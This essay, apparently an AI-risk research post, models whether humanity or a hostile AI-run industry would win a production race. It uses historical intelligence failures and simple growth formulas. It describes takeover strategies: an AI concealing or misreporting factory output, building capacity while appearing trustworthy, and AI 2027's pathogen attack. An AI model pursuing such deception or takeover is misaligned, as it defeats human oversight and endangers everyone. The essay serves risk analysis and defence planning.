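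Aerial and satellite photographs finally settled the question, and the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* gives them much of the credit. In January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, personally looked through pictures from the Corona spy satellites, according to Military Wiki. Gilpatric had strongly believed in the gap. Soviet launchers were big enough to spot easily, but the two men found none.

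### What German leaders expected of their enemies

The missile gap and tank estimates were too high, but German leaders underestimated American production. Nagorski, a writer on the period, quotes Adolf Hitler telling his generals in September 1940 that American rearmament would not peak before 1945. American munitions output peaked in 1944, so the forecast was only about a year off. But it was misleading about the danger, because so much of the growth came early.

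By Goldsmith's estimates, Germany made more munitions than the United States in 1941 but less than half as much in 1942. Germany declared war on the United States in December 1941, so anyone in Berlin who relied on that year's output to predict American production would have badly underestimated it.

In October 1942, Hermann Goering, the head of the German air force, was still mocking the "astronomical figures of American production" (*Field Marshal Hermann Goering's Broadcast (Excerpts)*, 1942). He conceded only that Americans were good at making cars, radios and razor blades, and argued that no country could raise an army of several million and triple its workforce at the same time. The speech is weak evidence of what Goering believed, because he was trying to reassure the public.

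There is some evidence that Goering ignored better information. In testimony published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, a senior air force inspector said he had roughly known British aircraft output and the supplies coming from America. He said he had warned Goering that Germany could not keep up its attack on Britain while fighting in the east, and that Goering had disagreed. A witness at a war crimes trial had a strong motive to claim he had been right, but the account shows how an accurate estimate can fail to change a decision.

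German estimates of Soviet strength erred in both directions. The website Military Review describes a German army handbook of January 1941 that listed 452 Soviet arms plants and greatly overestimated their production of tanks and ammunition. Its newest data were from 1938. Megargee writes in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that the Germans put the Red Army at 2 million men when it had more than 5 million. In a secret recording from June 1942, quoted by We Are The Mighty, Hitler says that if anyone had told him a country could start with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. That figure is a stock built up over many years, so the Germans could overestimate yearly output and still be surprised by the total.

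The more serious mistake was underestimating what Soviet industry could do under attack. German intelligence knew of a plan to move 40 to 50% of it east of the Ural mountains but thought this impossible, according to *Aerial warfare during Operation Barbarossa*. German forces later captured 147 of the plants in the handbook, about a third, yet Soviet tank output still rose 3.7x in 1942. Even a perfect count of Soviet factories in 1941 would not have been enough to predict this, and a count of an AI's factories could be just as poor a guide to how quickly it could convert or rebuild them.

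### Old figures and fast growth

The age of an estimate matters much more when industry grows quickly. If nothing else is wrong with the estimate, the true size divided by the estimated size is

2^(age of the estimate / doubling time)

For an industry that doubles every year, an estimate 18 months old is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8. The table gives the corresponding factors for the range of doubling times that seems most reasonable in the first years of steady growth.

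| Age of the estimate | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 4 | 8 | 35 |

An economy that grows 3% a year is only about 5% larger after 18 months, so statistical offices can publish estimates that late without much error. But three-year-old data, like the German handbook's, would be nearly useless for an industry that doubled every seven months.

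Wartime analysts sometimes estimated enemy production quickly. By January 1945 they knew the November 1944 output of Panther tanks, and their later reports on V-2 rockets lagged production by only about two weeks. By contrast, American agencies took almost four years to correct their first large overestimate of Soviet missiles. An industry that doubled yearly would grow about 13-fold in that time.

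Even a delay of weeks can matter if a leader ignores new production. By early September 1940, Goering was insisting that Britain had only 150 fighters left, according to the Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020). Fighter Command had begun the Battle of Britain with more than 600, and British aircraft production overtook Germany's that year. Hitler switched to bombing London, which gave Fighter Command time to repair and restock.

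Analysts can project old figures forward only if they have a good estimate of the growth rate. Suppose they count an industry twice, a year apart, and each count may be wrong by up to 20% in either direction. If the industry doubled between counts, they could estimate its growth at anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Projecting the second count forward by 18 months could then give anything from less than half the industry's true size to more than twice it. A third and fourth count would narrow the range, but the industry would keep growing while analysts made them.

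The time people need to respond adds to the delay. If the newest figures are 18 months old and the human side takes another 18 months to convert its factories, an industry that doubles every year will be eight times the size given in those figures when the new weapons start to arrive. Late detection could therefore erase much of the human side's advantage from a larger starting share.

### What analysts can see today

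Large new factories are hard to hide because they take at least several months to build, and commercial satellites photograph almost all of the world's land every day. Denain and Rivière's estimate of floor space implies that factories making ten million humanoid robots a year would cover about ten square kilometres, before counting their suppliers. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, China. They couldn't tell from the images how many of the silos would ever hold a missile, so this was again evidence of capacity.

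Aerial photographs of factories have the same limitation. Willow Run would have looked finished from the air long before Ford could build bombers there in large numbers. Electricity use is better evidence that machines are running, and satellites can also detect the heat of blast furnaces and cement kilns. But an industry that came to use less power for each robot would grow faster than its electricity use, and one that ran on its own solar panels would not appear in a utility's records.

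Data centres are among the easiest parts of an AI-run industry to track. Since late 2025 the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of the power capacity of the largest ones, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. The cooling equipment is often visible from above, and its size indicates roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Power estimates would help people judge how many robots an AI could direct, though chips spread across thousands of ordinary data centres would be harder to count.

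Customs records can help estimate production that relies on imported parts. China publishes the weight of its magnet exports every month, so outsiders could tell within weeks that its 2025 export controls had cut supplies. The weight of magnets or gears a country imports gives a rough upper limit on the number of robots it could build from them. But parts can arrive through other countries, as Chinese drone parts did in Ukraine, and magnets that an AI made in its own plant would not appear in customs records.

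Robot production is hard to measure even now, when manufacturers have good reason to advertise it. The highest count of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 is about twice the lowest. By Counterpoint's count, shipments had almost quadrupled in a year, so a twofold disagreement equals about six months of growth. An AI that wanted to confuse people could easily make the estimates disagree more.

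### What could stay hidden

The physical signs analysts usually look for depend partly on people. A growing factory fills its car park, advertises jobs and keeps its lights on at night. The automated machine shops in China and Japan show these signs much less. An AI could also refit existing car plants, which would look almost the same from above, or spread production over many small workshops, as Ukraine did to avoid Russian bombs. Dispersal would be less attractive for steel mills and power stations, which would also have to grow for the whole industry to keep doubling.

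It would be even harder to tell who effectively controlled a factory. An AI that managed plants for human owners would not need to hide them, and their output might appear in monthly official statistics. But satellite images can't show whether the plants could keep running without people's cooperation. The best test would be to interrupt labour, power or deliveries for a few days, though owners would dislike the cost.

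The AI might also be the main source of the statistics, since managing a factory includes keeping its records. It could report new machines as replacements for old ones, or overstate a rival's production to win support for its own. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do something like this when each warns its own military about the other country's weapons. Like the Air Force in the late 1950s, a defence company that made money from the orders would have little reason to check the estimates.

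People could guard against this while they still had access to the sites. Inspectors could count the machines, and utilities could read the electricity meters without relying on the AI's software. People could then compare these figures with the weight of steel going in and finished goods coming out. A large deception would be difficult because the AI would have to falsify several independent records consistently. These checks are quick, so the estimates could be weeks old instead of 18 months old.

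## Who would win the production race, and under which assumptions?

Suppose inspectors discover that an AI controlling 1% of the world's industrial capacity has turned against people, and that its industry doubles every year. The time people have left depends mainly on the AI's starting share of capacity (*s*), its doubling time (*d*), and the delay while it rearranges its industry for fast growth (*L*).

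The model below is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published forecast. Call the world's capacity 1, so that the AI starts with *s* and the human side with 1 − *s*. The human side stays the same size. Once the delay is over, the AI's capacity at time *t* is *s* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Setting this equal to 1 − *s* and solving for *t* gives

crossover time = *L* + *d* × log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*)

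The logarithm is the number of doublings the AI needs to catch up. At 1%, the human side is 99 times as large, so catching up takes 6.6 doublings. The table shows the crossover time in years, before adding the delay.

| Starting share | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
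| 10% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that starts with a tenth of the share needs only 3.3 more doublings to reach the same output, but doubling the time each doubling takes also doubles the total time it needs, whatever its starting share.

The construction delay matters about as much as the AI's starting size or its doubling time. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an economy that runs day and night with six-month construction delays needs about six years to quadruple. Steady yearly doubling would take two, so the delay adds about four years. An AI that starts at 1% of its rival's size and doubles yearly would then catch up after 10.6 years. Doubling times of seven to 18 months seem most reasonable with methods close to today's, and with the same delay they would put the catch-up at 8 to 14 years.

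All these figures assume that the AI's industry can run without human suppliers. If it can't, people could stop it by cutting off its supplies, and there would be no race.

### Weapons or more factories

The table also assumes that the AI puts all its output into growth, which leaves it defenceless. If it instead spent 40% on arms, the share of output that the American war programme took at the end of 1942, it would have only 60% left to reinvest. A one-year doubling time would then lengthen to 1/0.6 years, or 20 months, and the crossover from a 1% start would move from 6.6 years to 11.

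An AI that could choose when to fight would make more weapons by building factories first. If it always spent 40% of its output on arms, the weapons it made over five years would be worth 6.7 times its starting yearly output. If it instead built only factories for about three and a half years and then only weapons, they would be worth 17 times that output. In practice it would gain less, because a plant that makes furnaces can't quickly switch to making missiles.

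The AI would also be almost unarmed for those three and a half years, so building first suits an AI that people trust or haven't noticed. An AI already at war would have to grow more slowly.

### What a twentyfold human surge would achieve

Suppose the human side raised arms from 2% to 40% of its output over three years, a twentyfold surge, and then held them there.

An AI that starts with 1% of the human side's industrial capacity, doubles it yearly and has no conversion delay would catch up in 6.6 years if it reinvested everything. By then it would have no weapons, while the human side would have made about 92 years' worth at its old peacetime rate. If the AI had instead devoted 40% of its output to arms throughout, it would have about 7 years' worth by the same measure, and its industry would be only a sixth as large as the human side's.

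Drawing level in capacity is therefore not the same as drawing level in weapons. An AI that reinvested everything until the crossover and then spent 40% on arms would need about three and a half more years to match the human stockpile. (These sums ignore losses in battle and weapons that become obsolete.)

People would lose much of this advantage by detecting the danger late. If they noticed it after 18 months and took another 18 months to convert their factories, they would have about 35 years' worth of weapons at the crossover instead of 92. But even the full surge wouldn't delay the crossover unless people used the weapons against the AI's industry.

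### Destroying factories faster than they multiply

If an industry doubles every year, an opponent must destroy half of it once a year to hold it at a constant size. If it doubles every six months, the opponent must destroy three quarters of it once a year. An AI that spends 40% of its output on arms grows more slowly, so in the one-year case destroying about a third a year would be enough, though its factories would be better defended.

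Attacking steadily works better than waiting for the end of the year. If an industry grows from 1 unit to 2 over the year, an opponent that waits until the end must destroy 1 unit to return it to its starting size. An opponent that attacks all year has to destroy only 0.69 units, because destroyed factories can't help build others.

A single attack that destroyed 90% of the AI's industry would set it back only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year. If the AI retaliated and destroyed half the human side's capacity, it would bring the crossover forward by one doubling time.

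The job is far easier at the start. If the world's manufacturing buildings and equipment are worth roughly $30 trillion, half of the AI's industry would be worth $150 billion when its share is 1%, and around $15 trillion at the crossover.

The Second World War suggests that destroying even a third of a large, defended industry every year is very hard. German munitions output doubled between 1942 and 1944 despite Allied bombing. Even the raids on Schweinfurt's bearing plants reduced output only temporarily. But modern missiles are much more accurate, and power lines and transformers are easier targets than machine tools. So people could probably stop a small AI-run industry from growing if they knew where it was, but not one that had spread across several countries and had its own air defences.

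### If people automate too

So far the human side has stayed the same size. If it grows as well, only the difference between the two growth rates helps the AI. With a human doubling time of *D*, and leaving out the delay,

crossover time = log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

The table gives the result in years for an AI that starts at 1%.

| Human doubling time | AI reinvests everything and doubles yearly | AI spends 40% on arms and doubles every 20 months |
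| --- | --- | --- |
| No growth | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| 20 years, as today | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| 5 years | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 66 |
| 1 year | never | never |

People could therefore gain a lot of time without matching the AI's growth. If they doubled their production every two years while the AI armed itself, the AI would need 66 years to catch up. If both sides grew equally fast, the AI would stay at 1%.

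An AI that started with 1% of world industrial capacity and doubled it yearly would need a head start of 6.6 years to draw level with people who had not yet begun to automate. Binder's point that a two-year lead means four times the production applies to two countries of similar size. After a two-year lead, this AI would have only about 4% as much industry as people had, and that ratio would hold if both sides then doubled yearly. To draw level in two years, it would have to start with at least 20% of world capacity.

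People would probably automate. Binder argues that a ban would be very hard to maintain, because factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and even a joint ban by the United States and China would have to cover everyone else. In his interview with Moorhouse, he also argues that competition makes low growth an unstable policy. A military race would push countries to invest a very large share of their output, since a rival could overtake them within a few years.

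But automated factories need AI to run them. If people used AI systems that were secretly on the hostile AI's side, every new robot plant would add to that AI's share instead of their own, and the investment could lose them the race. Automation therefore helps the human side only if people have AI they can trust, or at least control.

### How one country might outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025) gives the fullest argument that one side could become dominant through growth alone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and deliberately leaves out military intervention.

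If all countries grow at the same steady rate, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. But Davidson thinks that under full automation growth could keep speeding up. In the equation behind his charts, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and larger economies grow faster.

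In a hypothetical world of two blocs that don't trade with each other, one has 60% of world output and the other has 40%. If the larger bloc takes two years to double its output, it doubles it again in one year and a third time in six months. Over those three and a half years, the smaller bloc's output grows only 2.4-fold, and the larger bloc's share rises from 60% to 83%.

This equation assumes that the growth rate of robots doubles each time their number doubles. That is the fastest acceleration in Davidson and Hadshar's estimated range, in which the number of robots doubles one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The equation can't hold for long, because output would become infinite after four years. Slower acceleration would still favour the larger bloc, but its lead would take longer to build.

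One objection Davidson considers is that other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the leader. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it this way if everyone had the same technology. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

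Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat to negotiate better terms. This reply assumes that both sides lose about equally. A country that lost access to the only maker of advanced chip-printing machines could lose much more than the country that kept access.

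Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can copy it by buying a robot and taking it apart. To block this, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, and they would have strong reasons to sell. AI can design a better robot, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI systems would therefore probably end up instructing workers in foreign factories, for example in Germany, and the new robots would be there too. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

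### How much of this applies to an AI acting alone

The essay's closest case to a production race is a single company with a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world, a total that includes much more than factories. If its rivals would catch up in AI after nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake theirs and everyone else's in time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects at first, this would take more than eight and a half years.

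He later decided that a company had a better chance than this calculation suggests, because its robots might multiply faster by the time rivals caught up. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, he describes what might be the most plausible case, in which the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps falling. He would still bet against the company, which would have to double its capital every 17 days on average to overtake $400 trillion in six months.

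An AI acting alone would share some of the company's advantages. It could refuse any trade that helped its rivals, and it wouldn't have domestic competitors selling its inventions abroad. But accelerating growth would not by itself help it catch up. If growth speeds up with size and both sides have the same technology, a human side with 99% of world capacity pulls further ahead. The AI would have to pass half of world capacity before people had comparable technology, or keep a large technical lead.

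A commenter who writes as one of the people behind *AI 2027* thought such a lead was realistic. They argued that if AI made technology advance 100 times faster, human engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. They thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else. Davidson replied that other countries would also have powerful AI, which would speed up copying as well as invention. He agreed that Germany might not catch up if its AI were six months behind while AI was improving fastest. But he thought it could catch up later, once AI improved more slowly, if industry still had years of growth ahead.

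They also disagreed about whether the leader could do without existing companies. Davidson's example was ASML, which makes chipmaking machines and could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the next AI company. The commenter suggested that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson pointed out that some of the company's secrets are on machines with no internet connection and in employees' heads, and that its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output. He seems right that replacing ASML would take months at least, long enough to use up a six-month lead.

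The commenter's claim about small countries depends on nobody attacking the leader or imposing a very strong embargo. An AI that people recognised as hostile could not count on this, so the argument is much stronger for an AI that appears friendly while it grows.

### Why people might win

People start with nearly all the world's factories, mines and power stations, and they could attack while the AI is still weak. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* takes the threat seriously and suggests that an AI's robotic industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy and that hiding it could be difficult.

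Research on the causes of war helps explain why people might strike early. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides want, so both would usually prefer some deal to fighting. The deal can fail if one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning today, and a war would destroy 20% of whatever the two sides are fighting over. By fighting now, people could expect to get 0.9 × 0.8, or 72% of the total. If they wait until the AI has the 90% chance, it could expect 72% from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave them more than 28%. The AI might promise them more today, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

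Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, including preventive war, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows too strong. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example and adds that faster shifts in power make war more likely, because the declining side has less time to arm or find allies. Gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining. Yearly doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards, but people could foresee it.

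Goldstein expects people and the AI to disagree about their chances of winning, partly because AI abilities are hard to measure and partly because many people will assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool. He does not predict that people would win. He notes that an AI that expected a preventive attack might strike first. In a production race, an early strike would help people if it made the AI fight with 1% of world industry instead of 20%.

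In an Asterisk interview, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI whose factories, mines, chip plants and robots need no mental or physical work from people. She thinks it could arrive soon, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never arrive. If it never does, an AI could still do great damage, but it could not win a long war of production, because its industry would fail without human help.

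The case that people would win depends mostly on the AI's starting share. It is very strong if that share is 1% and weak if it is 20%. It also requires governments to recognise the danger and act in time.

### Why an AI might win

People who expect an AI to win usually don't imagine it declaring war while it has only 1% of the world's industry. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that many people find an AI war comical because they picture the danger coming only from human misuse. He thinks the kind of AI he has in mind could defeat all of humanity. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman listed several ways an AI could gain power, including cyberattacks, control of robots and deals with human factions. He compared this to chess, where a strong player builds a better position before using it to capture pieces.

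The takeover in *AI 2027* follows this pattern. By the time the AI attacks, it has captured governments and the media, and everyone knows it could easily overpower them.

In the model, this AI avoids the race by raising its starting share above half before the conflict begins. A slower doubling time would delay its plan but not necessarily defeat it. It most needs people to keep trusting it. If they discovered its intentions when it had 5% of world industry, it would need to complete 4.2 more doublings while they attacked its factories and cut off its supplies. A rival AI might also overtake it while it waited.

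The next table compares several possible races. In each, the AI's industry doubles every year, the AI spends nothing on arms, and neither side destroys the other's factories.

| AI's position when the conflict begins | What people do | When the AI draws level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any share, but dependent on human supplies | Cut off the supplies | Never, because production stops |
| 1%, self-sufficient, with a four-year delay | Keep their capacity constant | After 10.6 years |
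| 1%, self-sufficient, with a two-year head start | Automate with AI they control, and also double yearly | Never |
| 30%, a large state whose people cooperate, with a four-year delay | Keep their capacity constant | After 5.2 years |
| 20%, in zones already built for fast growth | Keep their capacity constant | After 2 years |
| More than 50% | Anything | Already ahead |

The AI's starting position matters more than a shorter doubling time. For an AI that doubles yearly, starting at 20% instead of 1% saves 4.6 years, before counting the conversion delay. Halving its doubling time from a year to six months saves 3.3 years from a 1% start and one year from a 20% start.

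The side that chooses when the conflict begins therefore has a large advantage. In a conflict within the next few years, people would almost certainly outproduce the AI. If people first spent a decade building automated industry for an AI that only pretended to be on their side, the AI would probably outproduce them.

### Wars that production would not decide

A production race assumes that each side's weapons are about equally good. If one of the AI's weapons were worth four of the human side's, the AI would match human fighting power two doublings before it matched human arms output. If each were worth a hundred, an AI that started with 1% of human arms output could match human fighting power from the beginning.

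Some forecasters expect advantages on that scale. Davidson and MacAskill discuss how reaching twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The LessWrong commenter reckons that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed is like a 50-year lead in military technology, and that such leads have usually been decisive. An AI could design a better missile in a day, but it would still have to build, test and produce it, so its lead in deployed weapons would probably be much smaller than its lead in designs.

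Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between industry and victory. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this. Another reply in the discussion suggested that a country so far ahead economically might eventually find a way to disable its opponent's nuclear forces, or move much of its industry into space.

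It is harder to judge whether nuclear deterrence would work against an AI. An AI has no population to protect, but it needs data centres and power stations, which people could threaten. The threat would be less credible if these sites were next to cities or if people also depended on them. An AI that kept copies of itself in many countries might also care less about losing any one site.

Biological weapons would need the least industry. In *AI 2027*, the number of tanks and missiles on each side does not affect the outcome, because the AI releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens in major cities, activates them with a chemical spray after they have infected almost everyone, and sends drones after the survivors.

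If such an attack killed the people who ran the power stations, mines and chip plants, the AI's hardware would begin to fail unless robots could take over their work. But after the attack, the AI would need only enough industry to maintain itself and grow, which could be much less than half of the world's capacity. An AI willing to kill almost everyone could therefore be ready to attack years before it could win a production race.
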